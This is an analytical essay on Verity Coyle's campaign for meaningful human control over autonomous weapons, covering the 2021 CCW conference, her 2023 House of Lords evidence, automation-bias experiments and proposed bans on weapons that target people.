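# Verity Coyle on meaningful human control over the use of force

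## Coyle and the campaign for human control of weapons, 2013 to 2022

Verity Coyle is an arms campaigner who argues that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force, and that states should write this into a treaty. Her argument concerns autonomous weapons systems, which, once someone has activated them, use sensors to determine where and when to apply force without human intervention. Campaigners call them "killer robots". Coyle has spoken about them as an adviser to Amnesty International, as a member of the steering committee of the Stop Killer Robots coalition and, more recently, as a deputy director at Human Rights Watch. Stop Killer Robots names Amnesty as a co-founder, and Human Rights Watch is another. The three organisations' statements often share wording.

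Coyle's earlier work was on the arms trade. According to *Verity Coyle*, a biography from the Stimson Center, a research institute where Coyle was a nonresident fellow, Coyle spent ten years at Amnesty International UK. Coyle led teams there on several subjects, including the 2010 to 2013 negotiations for the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. After consulting for Oxfam, Coyle coordinated research for the Control Arms coalition and ran the ATT Monitor, which published annual reports on the treaty. Coyle then joined Amnesty's International Secretariat in London as senior adviser on military, security and policing matters.

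Coyle's present job covers landmines, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons as well as autonomous ones, according to Human Rights Watch's *Verity Coyle*. Coyle probably started it between April 2025 and April 2026. In April 2025 Common Dreams, an American news site, still described Mary Wareham as deputy director of the same division, which Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham* now lists as a former post. By 29 April 2026 Coyle was giving interviews as deputy director, including one for Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Coyle was therefore still at Amnesty when making the statements of 2021 and 2022 and when giving evidence to a House of Lords committee in April 2023.

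### What makes a weapon autonomous

Deen's *US, Russia Stall Attempts to Ban Killer Robots* summarises a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross on how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates or launches the weapon, its sensors take readings from the surroundings, and its software compares them with a target profile, such as a shape or a heat signature. If they match, the weapon strikes. The user does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike, and may not know them. In *Filling the Empty Box*, the legal scholar Amoroso and the philosopher of science Tamburrini point to loitering weapons, which search an area for so long that the conditions that justified the launch can change before the weapon finds a match.

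A remotely piloted drone also puts distance between user and target, but its crew watches a video feed, picks the target and decides when to fire. Some other weapons, such as Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot at incoming rockets and shells, can select and engage targets while a person supervises and keeps the power to abort. A Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021), therefore simplified a little too much when it distinguished fully autonomous weapons from drones by their lack of a human-operated "kill switch". Human Rights Watch accepts in *Killer Robots* that some autonomous weapons have existed for years within narrow limits of place, duration and type, and it is concerned about weapons that escape those limits.

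A human crew does not guarantee a sound decision either. Deen recalls that an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, as many as seven of them children, after US forces misidentified the target. The campaign claims that a person should make the decision and answer for it, not that people decide well.

In 2021 it was uncertain whether an autonomous weapon had already attacked people. That March, a UN panel had reported on the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made quadcopter, in Libya. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, wrote that the drone had likely tracked and targeted fleeing fighters. Reuters reported only that the first autonomous drone attack "may have already occurred".

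The legal argument draws on two bodies of law. International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and Coyle explained its two most relevant rules to Common Dreams in 2026. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, so it allows some civilian deaths and requires a judgement about how many are too many. International human rights law protects individuals in both peace and war, so it also governs the police. It forbids states to arbitrarily deprive anyone of life.

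### "Meaningful human control"

The campaign began with a demand for a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012), published a month after Stop Killer Robots formed, announced *Losing Humanity*, a report that urged governments to prohibit fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British organisation named after the article in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. In an April 2013 paper on the UK's policy towards fully autonomous weapons, and in later papers, the organisation presented meaningful human control over individual attacks as a requirement of international law.

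Several governments immediately showed interest in the phrase "meaningful human control", unlike the call for a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the phrase succeeded because it is easy to understand and because its ambiguity lets states with opposed positions talk about the same thing. It also lets negotiators discuss how much control people should have over any given weapon without settling the intractable question of where automation ends and autonomy begins. At least until the term is defined, a government can endorse human control without giving up any weapon systems.

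Meaningful human control had no generally accepted definition. By August 2018 government experts in Geneva had agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force, but their consensus went no further. Amoroso and Tamburrini, writing in 2019, called the requirement "little more than an empty box". They criticised a Dutch approach under which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. They argued that this may suit a fixed target that planners know about in advance, but it leaves a loitering weapon unrestrained after launch. A single strict rule for every weapon would be too restrictive, since it would treat a defence against rockets like a machine that searches for targets in a town. They proposed a scale instead. At one end a person selects the target and starts the attack; further along, a person approves the machine's choice or can veto it; at the far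 end the machine proceeds alone. They would make human selection of the target the default and have states negotiate exceptions, such as supervised autonomy for purely defensive systems.

### Amnesty brings in the police

Most of this discussion concerned soldiers. Amnesty International turned to law enforcement in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), a briefing on five human rights issues. It pointed out that the Geneva talks did not cover policing and argued that autonomous weapons could not meet policing standards. It also argued that the semi-autonomous weapons that companies were already developing for police threatened human rights, that new weapons need independent legal review if states fail to prohibit them, and that autonomy in weapons erodes accountability.

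Most of the argument is in the section on policing standards. Under UN principles adopted in 1990, police must try non-violent means first where they can, and may use firearms only against grave threats such as an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. To follow these rules, a machine would have to assess how imminent a threat was and who posed it, then determine whether persuasion or a less harmful weapon would be enough. Amnesty thought compliance "virtually inconceivable". The test is different in armed conflict, where humanitarian law generally determines which killings are arbitrary. A weapon could therefore pass a legal review for use in war and still be unlawful for police to use.

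Amnesty's case rests partly on a forecast about what machines can do, which better machines could prove wrong. Its claim that states must never delegate decisions over life and death does not depend on how well machines perform. The evidence that such weapons would reach the police was also indirect. Amnesty listed products such as RiotBot, a Spanish robot that its maker advertised for riot control. It acknowledged that people still controlled the targeting and firing of the listed weapons, but considered full autonomy "only a matter of time".

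Amnesty International asked for a pre-emptive ban that would include less-lethal weapons, such as robots firing tear gas or rubber bullets, and for a moratorium if states would not agree to a ban. It also presented the demand for a ban to the government experts in Geneva.

Coyle brought the same pairing of war and policing to a wider public with the launch of Escape the Scan, a filter for Instagram and Facebook that imitated features of weapons in development, such as facial recognition. Amnesty International Ireland (2021) dates the launch to 2 November 2021. In Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots*, Coyle called machine decisions over life and death "an assault on human dignity" and warned that they would intensify "digital dehumanisation", the campaigners' term for reducing people to data that a machine then acts on. Coyle wanted a legally binding treaty to stop the weapons from spreading.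 Amnesty and the coalition added in a joint text that face, gait and voice recognition systems had failed to recognise women, people of colour and people with disabilities. Those failures are a reason to distrust weapons built on the same technology, but they were not found in tests of weapons.

### The conference of December 2021

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that deals with particular weapons in separate protocols. Its members took up autonomous weapons in November 2013, on a French proposal, and held a first meeting of experts in May 2014. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a measure that all the others support. Overton (2026) noted in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, at the time of the November 2026 conference, that members had still not agreed on any binding rules after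 13 years.

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described the one in December 2021 as an important opportunity for the talks. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) outlined two options for states, which were to open negotiations on a new protocol or to leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere. States met from 13 to 17 December and did neither, agreeing instead to spend ten days in 2022, finances permitting, considering proposals and possible measures.

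Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel chiefly responsible. Kahn also counted the United Kingdom among the states opposed to binding restrictions. The American representative, whose government had proposed a voluntary code of conduct, called the outcome "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out. At the same conference, Russia and Cuba alone blocked a proposal for consultations on the protocol on incendiary weapons.

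Campaigners said that a minority had thwarted a majority, but counts of that majority differed. Human Rights Watch named 40 countries that had called for new law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons, including China, which wanted to prohibit only their use. It said dozens more had supported the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. Amnesty counted 68 countries in favour of a legal instrument. Of the two figures, only Amnesty's exceeds half of the CCW's membership, and support for "a legal instrument" can mean much less than support for a ban.

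Coyle responded on the closing day. Her statement in Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* refers to the conference as having failed "today", which dates it to 17 December 2021, and Deen gives the same date for an Amnesty statement on the outcome. Coyle said the CCW had again shown that it could not make meaningful progress, and that "it's now time that committed states take the lead on an external process". The models for such a process were the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which groups of willing states had negotiated in talks hosted by Canada and Norway.

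Coyle said more to Kahn, whose article appeared five days later. She called the conference "a car crash" but said it gave the "60-odd" countries in favour of a ban a reason to start a parallel process in which no state could use the consensus rule against the majority. According to Kahn, she also thought a new forum could deal with law enforcement and civil wars, which she considered outside the CCW's mandate. This is right about policing, but on civil wars it conflicts with Amnesty's own 2015 paper, which records that the parties agreed in 2001 to apply the CCW to internal armed conflicts and excluded only riots and other disturbances short of war.

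Fewer states had committed to a ban than Kahn's list suggests. It included Norway and the Netherlands among countries in favour of a ban and among possible hosts for negotiations. Amnesty International's *Towards a ban on killer robots* (2021) was more cautious, reporting that New Zealand had committed itself to a ban, but that Norway's new government had promised steps to "regulate" the weapons and the Dutch government had received legal advice to pursue a prohibition.

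A treaty made this way binds only the states that join it, and the United States has joined neither the landmine nor the cluster munitions treaty. Supporters reply that such treaties also change the behaviour of states and companies outside them. Many manufacturers stopped making landmines, and in 2014 the United States promised not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula. Robert Trager, a professor of international relations who attended the Geneva meeting, doubted that the precedent would apply to autonomous weapons. Trager told Kahn that states are unlikely to give up these weapons if they expect an adversary to acquire them, and that the governments that renounced landmines had known exactly what they were losing.

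Coyle still relied on the precedent of the Mine Ban Treaty in 2026, telling Common Dreams that major military powers "eventually abide by" norms that other states create. But Common Dreams had reported in April 2025 that several European Union and NATO members were withdrawing from the treaty, which weakened the precedent.

In Britain, which opposed a new treaty, the campaign also worked through Parliament. On 7 September 2022 Coyle gave oral evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, an informal group of MPs and peers. Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022) lists the Bishop of Oxford, a researcher from the Royal United Services Institute and a technologist from the company Rebellion Defence among the other witnesses. UNA-UK, which provided the British campaign's coordinator, recorded in its *Summary of recent UK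 parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons* the hope that the House of Lords would go further and hold a one-year inquiry into autonomous weapons. The Lords held the inquiry, and Coyle appeared before its committee in April 2023.

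## What human control requires: Coyle's evidence to the House of Lords, April 2023

Coyle gave evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee on 27 April 2023. The other witnesses were Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Alexander Blanchard, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. Coyle appeared for Amnesty and usually said "we", so her answers give Amnesty's position as well as her own. The peers asked about one thing at a time, so her argument is scattered through the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) and needs some piecing together.

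The chair began by asking why AI in weapons deserves special concern. Coyle replied that the difference between autonomous weapons and many conventional ones "boils down to the question of meaningful human control". She said nobody can use autonomous weapons in compliance with humanitarian or human rights law without such control. She meant control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking a target. On this view, a drone may take off, navigate and land by itself as long as people control what it strikes.

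Coyle did not spell out the legal reasoning, but it is easy to supply. Distinction and proportionality require someone to assess a particular attack, and a user who does not know what the weapon will hit, or when, will struggle to do so. This reasoning is strong for a weapon that searches a town, but much weaker where there are no civilians to hit. Taddeo told the same session that a fully autonomous weapon in submarine warfare might carry little risk of indiscriminate harm. Humanitarian law alone therefore does not fully support Coyle's claim, unless limits that people set in advance count as control, as her other answers suggest they do.

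### Judgement, understanding and accountability

Coyle's answers support three requirements for meaningful human control: people must exercise judgement over the use of force, understand what the weapon will do, and be accountable for the result. She did not give a numbered test or a threshold at which control becomes meaningful.

The requirement of judgement follows from her definition of a killer robot as a weapon that uses force when something matches its target profile, "without any human intervention in that step". Coyle objected to delegating decisions over life and death in this way, but did not say what an operator must consider before a strike or how long that should take. She accepted that certain missile defences could remain in use. Some of these fire without anyone approving each shot, so human judgement can apparently come earlier, when a person sets the weapon's operating limits.

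When Baroness Hodgson asked about malfunctions and outside interference, Coyle called for a ban on systems that "cannot adequately predict, control or explain their effects". Presumably the users must do the predicting and explaining. They need to predict the effects before a launch, while explanation matters mostly afterwards, when investigators want to know why the weapon struck what it did. Coyle later asked whether such systems are auditable. Taddeo considered limited predictability intrinsic to AI and said that better knowledge of the systems would not remove it. If that is right, Coyle's ban would cover most weapons that use AI to choose targets on a strict reading of "adequately", but few on a loose one.

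Lord Mitchell asked about AI that analyses intelligence which may later inform the use of a weapon. Coyle answered that the same issues arise wherever the analysis informs targeting. She asked whether the outputs are reliable, what biases the training data has introduced, and who would be accountable for "a catastrophic miscalculation" that began with an opaque system. Her answer extends her argument considerably, because software that recommends a target applies no force and so falls outside her definition of a killer robot. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, likewise urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons, because bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight of targeting.

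### Which weapons Coyle would ban

In her answer to Baroness Hodgson, Coyle proposed banning systems that use machine learning to change their own mission-critical parameters, because the weapon could end up operating on parameters its commander had not approved. She would also ban systems whose target profile, period of activation and area of operation are too broad for anyone to predict the outcome. Other systems could stay in use, with frequent testing and oversight, if all three are narrow and the target profile describes military objects. Coyle wanted a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

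The Kargu-2, the Turkish drone that a UN panel had reported on in Libya, shows why such a rule has to cover use as well as design. Lord Grocott asked for a real system that was at least nearly a killer robot, and Coyle named this one. Operators can switch its autonomous functions on and off, so the same drone can be under human control on one flight and outside it on the next, and no one can tell which from the hardware alone. Blanchard added that it was unclear whether anyone had used the drone in autonomous mode. He said manufacturers tend to advertise full autonomy because it sells, then revise the specification once the weapon attracts publicity. Investigators could establish which mode was used only from records of the settings and sensor readings for each strike, which is a practical reason to want systems they can audit.

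Coyle told Lord Grocott that such weapons were close to being operational. Under her own definition, they seem to have been operational already, since it does not mention learning or sophistication. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out that the similar American definition covers Iron Dome, some loitering weapons and arguably landmines.

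Coyle gave no figures for what counts as too broad. An invented example shows the effect of limits on area and time. Suppose a commander can release a weapon that attacks anything matching the profile of an armoured vehicle. On a short mission it searches 1 square kilometre for 10 minutes, and on a long one it searches 100 square kilometres for 24 hours. The long mission covers 100 times the area and lasts 144 times as long, so the exposure, measured as area multiplied by time, is 14,400 times as great.

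Before the short mission, the commander could study recent images of the whole area, see that the only vehicles there were tanks, and reasonably expect little to change in ten minutes. No commander could know before the long mission what would match the profile by the following afternoon. Farm machinery might replace the tanks, a crew might try to surrender, or a column might park beside a hospital. The commander would approve a description of targets without knowing which attacks would follow.

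Exposure is only a rough guide. A square kilometre of city centre can hold more civilians than 100 square kilometres of desert, and a target profile that fits one type of radar is safer than one that fits any large vehicle. These differences may be a good reason to keep numerical limits out of a treaty, but someone then has to decide what "too broad" means for each weapon. Coyle's wording also leaves it unclear whether a weapon would be banned if one limit is excessive or only if all three are.

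### A stricter standard

Amoroso and Tamburrini leave less to discretion. They keep human selection of targets as the default, as in their earlier work, but explain the purpose of that control more fully. They say it must allow a person to stop a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, ensure that someone can be held criminally responsible, and ensure that decisions about people's lives come from a moral agent, which a machine is not. Coyle made much the same points to the Lords but did not turn them into rules.

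Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules are if-then statements. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets the degree of human control. Under one rule, the exception for purely defensive systems holds only in a sufficiently structured setting. A machine may select people for a human to approve or reject only in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. A weapon's ability to learn, loiter or swarm counts in favour of stricter control. They rule out weapons that operate with no further human involvement, unless the area is so small and the period so short that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a person.

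The long mission in the example clearly fails this standard, but the short one might pass. The Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon, can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar. A person would need to choose its targets, because an enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school in that time. It is unclear how Coyle's rule applies to the Harpy, which has a narrow target profile but a long period of activation.

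The two approaches differ most over weapons that no rule mentions. Under Coyle's wording, states would ban the systems that fail her test and permit the rest under conditions, so critics of a new weapon would have to show that it was too unpredictable. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid a weapon to select its own targets until states had agreed on an exception, so whoever wanted to use it would have to make the case for it. They also explicitly ask that operators be able to see why the machine proposes a target and that they train in its likely failures, which Coyle only implied.

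### Do people who approve targets exercise judgement?

Human approval is of little use if the operator approves everything. Taddeo warned the Lords that operators under stress may accept the machine's answer uncritically unless they are properly trained and their organisation assures them that they can disagree. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and recent experiments differ on how common it is.

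The most worrying result is in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The study showed 135 participants a rapid series of images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies, then repeated one image without its symbol and asked which it had carried. A robot, which had already warned them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs, then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8%, not far above chance. The task was a memory test designed to make people unsure of themselves, not to model real targeting. But the result does show that people can defer heavily to a robot even when they have full formal authority over the decision.

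Future officers did better in an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) (Lauren Kahn, not the Kahn who wrote about the 2021 conference). In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each image. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. When an algorithm's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively,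 while this made almost no difference to the comparison group.

The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so something else about the cadets, perhaps their training, may explain it. But Kahn and colleagues measured these errors only in rounds where the image showed enough for people to check the advice, and people on a battlefield often won't have enough information to do that. Kahn and colleagues also warn against rejecting correct advice. By their account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot the aircraft down.

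*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a replica of a real system that helps to choose military targets. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel were averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, though explanations reduced the aversion. The legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but more detailed information closed the gap, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. This counts against the idea that soldiers merely rubber-stamp a machine's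 proposals. However, an approval rate does not show whether people approved the right strikes, and an explanation that makes them readier to accept a recommendation helps only if the recommendation is sound.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues in Australia, reports simulations run in 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where participants were confident in what they saw for themselves.

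These studies used different people, tasks and kinds of advice, so any pattern among them is tentative. People seem to defer to a machine most when they cannot check its answer. If so, Coyle's requirement of judgement depends on the requirement of understanding, because an operator who cannot see why a system selected a target has little basis for judging that selection.

The experiments also leave out how fast such systems produce targets. Kahn and colleagues cite an American army corps that, using an AI system called Maven, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Even if every target passed a careful review, the destruction would far exceed what commanders could once inflict. Coyle's requirements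 concern the quality of each decision and would not by themselves prevent this.

### Lord Houghton's objection

Lord Houghton, a professional soldier by background, doubted that any of this called for a new legal framework. He said AI can inform a decision, make it or carry it out, and people worried about a system that did all three. He thought even such a system acceptable for a ship defending itself, where the target is easy to recognise and there is no time to deliberate. Whoever delegated authority to the system would, in his view, remain legally responsible. He argued that targeting directives and rules of engagement, which already regulate the battlefield heavily, would keep killer robots off it. He suggested that an external board could approve weapons that leave no room for proper human involvement if they had a 99.9% record in repeated tests, because commanders in the field are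 too burdened to make that judgement.

Taddeo and Blanchard answered him, but Coyle did not. Taddeo agreed about the board but said that nobody yet had the criteria for approving autonomous weapons, and warned that an officer might have to take responsibility for something they did not control or understand. Blanchard expected much of the work to be adapting existing frameworks. He noted that a legal review establishes only that a weapon is not inherently unlawful, and that a later upgrade can give an AI system functions the reviewers never examined.

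Earlier in the session, Coyle had told Lord Grocott that humanitarian law was not sufficient because these combinations of systems did not exist when states drew it up. On its own this argument is weak, because general rules such as distinction apply to weapons that nobody foresaw, and states have a duty to review new weapons for that reason. The argument is also hard to reconcile with her claim that using autonomous weapons without human control already breaks the law. If such use is already illegal, a treaty would mainly clarify and strengthen an existing prohibition.

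The history of the Brimstone, a British missile, gives Lord Houghton some support. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an early version that could only find its own targets was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select targets with a laser. But governments can rewrite those rules, which are national orders. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the American directive on autonomy in weapons would do much to secure human control if it didn't let senior officials override its limits. Governments' power to change or override their own rules is a better argument for a treaty than the one Coyle gave.

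Lord Houghton's point about responsibility holds better for some deployments than for others. Susanne Burri, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, argues that a commander is to blame for releasing a weapon without good grounds to think its harm will be permissible. On her view, a commander who knowingly took the risks of the long mission would be to blame. But war crimes require intent or knowledge, and a commander who relied in good faith on a weapon that then misread the scene could plausibly deny both, as could its programmers and reviewers. A soldier's honest mistake may also leave nobody criminally liable, but a court can at least examine what the soldier knew and intended.

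A test figure of 99.9% means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. Suppose the weapon in the invented example mistakes one in 1,000 civilian vehicles it scans for a target. If it scans one civilian vehicle on the short mission, the chance of a false match is 0.1%. At the same rate of encounters, it would scan 14,400 on the long mission and make about 14 false matches. Real errors would not increase in such exact proportion, and a weapon with a single warhead can act on only one of them. Even so, the same test record could justify the short mission and rule out the long one, so Lord Houghton's board would have to set limits on area and time much like those Coyle asked for.

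## Why Coyle would ban autonomous weapons that target people

Coyle told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a treaty should prohibit weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control. She also wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which she considered the more important point regarding the British Government's position.

Coyle's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover some weapons that her ban on uncontrollable weapons would not. Suppose an army fences off a strip of desert, posts warnings and, for ten minutes, switches on a gun that fires at anything with the shape and warmth of a person. The gun does not learn, and its commander can predict what it will do. It satisfies the limits on time and area that Coyle described to the peers, yet she would prohibit it. Similar weapons already exist. The International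 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) described sentry guns at certain borders and bases that select human targets by themselves, although to its knowledge a person still had to authorise the use of force.

The ban on targeting people therefore needs a premise of its own. Coyle's evidence suggests two, though she did not separate them. The first is that people's legal status can change so fast that no limit on time or area keeps the commander's judgement valid, since a soldier within those limits can still surrender. This premise applies the demand for human control to a hard case, and it would weaken if machines learned to recognise surrender reliably. The second is that letting a machine select people for attack wrongs them, even if the machine selects perfectly.

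### The grounds Coyle gave

Coyle gave most of her reasons in her first answer, about AI in weapons generally, so linking them to this ban requires some inference. She said autonomous weapons threaten the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. A remedy means the state investigates serious violations, punishes those responsible and compensates victims, which is hard when there is an accountability gap. She also mentioned bias, and later asked whether training data under-represents some groups.

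Coyle objected on grounds of dignity to delegating decisions over life and death to machines. Amnesty International had argued this for years. In *Stopping the killer robots before it's too late* (2014), it called killing by machine the "ultimate indignity" and objected to reducing humans to "mere objects". The term "digital dehumanisation" describes how this happens. The weapon registers sensor readings that fit a target profile, and nobody considers the person who produced them.

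Coyle also said that delegating such decisions raises concerns under the Martens clause. This provision, found in several humanitarian law treaties, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in situations that no treaty covers. A government therefore cannot argue that a weapon is lawful merely because no treaty mentions it. Lawyers dispute whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself, and Coyle did not claim that it does. The clause probably helps her more as a reason to negotiate a treaty, which could settle what "humanity" forbids here.

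### Why Coyle does not make lethality the test

The Geneva talks concern "lethal" autonomous weapons systems. Coyle told the peers that lethality is not the only measure of danger, and gave the example of a swarm that kills nobody but immobilises people and automates surveillance. A treaty confined to lethal weapons would leave governments free to use such a swarm, which could be highly oppressive. In Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), Maya Brehm describes a German army paper from that year which suggested that a ban on "lethal" anti-personnel systems would be enough, leaving out those that use less-lethal force. Lethality is also hard to establish in advance, because a rubber bullet can kill and a rifle shot may only wound.

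Coyle told Baroness Hodgson that "everything" that starts in the military ends up with police forces, which is an exaggeration. Her examples were tear gas and kinetic impact projectiles, such as rubber bullets, and she said their use now amounts in many cases to torture or other ill-treatment. Tear gas is a stronger example than she explained, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare but lets police use it. If states banned autonomous weapons only on the battlefield, police could likewise still be allowed to use them.

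Coyle's usual dignity argument does not easily cover the swarm, because immobilising someone is not a decision over life and death. She has to rely on other rights, such as security of person and the prohibition of ill-treatment. The argument about digital dehumanisation applies more easily, since a machine can reduce people to data to restrain them as well as to kill them.

### The Phalanx exchange

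Lord Hamilton asked Coyle whether she would scrap Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends Royal Navy ships against rockets and aircraft without human intervention. She set out her two proposed bans and suggested that Phalanx was a different use of weaponry. Lord Hamilton pointed out that an attacking aircraft would have a person in it. Coyle replied that such systems were already in use and operated under humanitarian law. The chair took this to mean that she would ban Phalanx, and she answered, "If it is targeting humans, yes."

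Later in the session she said she had misspoken. Phalanx works within defined limits of time and space, its operators can switch it on and off, and it neither learns nor changes its own parameters. She would therefore regulate it rather than ban it, under a treaty that requires permitted weapons to be kept under human control.

This correction does not answer Lord Hamilton's point about the pilot. Every feature Coyle listed concerns control, and the gun in the desert has them all. If those features were enough to exempt Phalanx from a ban, they would also exempt the desert gun, and the ban on targeting people would have no effect.

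The two weapons differ in their target profiles. Phalanx reacts to something flying at the ship and would fire even if the aircraft were empty, whereas the desert gun reacts to a human body. Coyle had come close to saying this in between, when she told Baroness Hodgson that permitted missile defences should have narrow "profiles of military objects". On this reading, a weapon targets people when signs of a person trigger the attack, so a weapon that targets an aircraft does not target the pilot, even if the pilot will almost certainly die. States drew a similar line in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines.

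The distinction works as a legal rule for crewed vehicles. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) would allow autonomous weapons to attack tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships, subject to strict limits. These are military objectives by nature, so their status is unlikely to change between launch and strike, and sensors can more easily distinguish them from civilian objects.

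The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects fits the dignity argument much less well. When Phalanx fires at an aircraft, nobody has weighed the pilot's life, and the system does not detect that there is a pilot. A targeted warship may have hundreds of people aboard. A supporter of the distinction could reply that a ship's crew using Phalanx is defending itself against an attack in progress. That would justify Phalanx but not a loitering weapon that searches for tanks.

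It also leaves a loophole for a drone that homes in on a particular mobile phone, because the drone's target profile is an object even though its real target is the phone's owner. The ICRC would close this loophole by restricting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, which excludes phones and civilian trucks. Coyle's phrase "military objects" could do the same if a treaty defined it that strictly.

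### The human rights case

Bonnie Docherty made a much fuller case for both bans in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which Human Rights Watch produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Coyle is not among its credited contributors. Docherty examines six rights and principles, and it is useful to ask whether each objection would still apply to a machine that made no mistakes.

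Her argument from the right to life mostly would not. Docherty doubts that machines can interpret people's behavior well enough to meet the legal standards for using force, in policing or in war. She adds that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, and that the machine may misclassify their fear as a threat. Amnesty did not stress this point in its 2015 briefing.

The right to peaceful assembly raises similar problems. Protesters may carry helmets, gas masks or mock weapons, and a peaceful march can meet violent opponents. Here part of the objection holds however accurate the machines are, because fear of them could keep people at home. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. That year, the UN human rights chief repeated a recommendation from independent UN experts that also rules out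 less-lethal autonomous weapons at assemblies. The recommendation would cover Coyle's swarm.

As evidence of discrimination, Docherty cites tests of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. Their error rates never exceeded 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women exceeded 20% in one system and 34% in the other two. Bias could also endanger young men if a weapon learned from military records in which most combatants were male. Better data might reduce these errors, but Docherty warns that collecting it could mean more surveillance of marginalised groups.

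Coyle objects on privacy grounds that developing AI-based weapons would require mass surveillance. This objection applies even if the weapons make no errors, but it barely applies to a gun that reacts to body heat. It would also apply to recognition software that only advises a human operator, so it does not specifically support a ban on autonomous weapons.

The right to a remedy matters after something has gone wrong. Commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Docherty argues that this doctrine works poorly for autonomous weapons, because an operator often cannot foresee what the weapon will do and cannot punish it. In the United States, legal immunities would also protect many manufacturers from civil claims.

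Dignity is the only one of the six objections that passes the test completely and applies to every autonomous weapon that targets people. Docherty writes that the objection would remain even if the weapons made no errors, because it concerns the process that leads to a death. Machines cannot understand the value of a life and have no compassion to restrain them. Developers also reduce people to data long before the attack, and the machines act on that data.

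### The Red Cross position

Since May 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and, separately, unpredictable ones. It originally gave both ethical and legal reasons. In its 2026 paper, it sets aside ethics, the Martens clause and policing and argues from humanitarian law alone, which tests whether the ban Coyle supports can be justified without the dignity argument.

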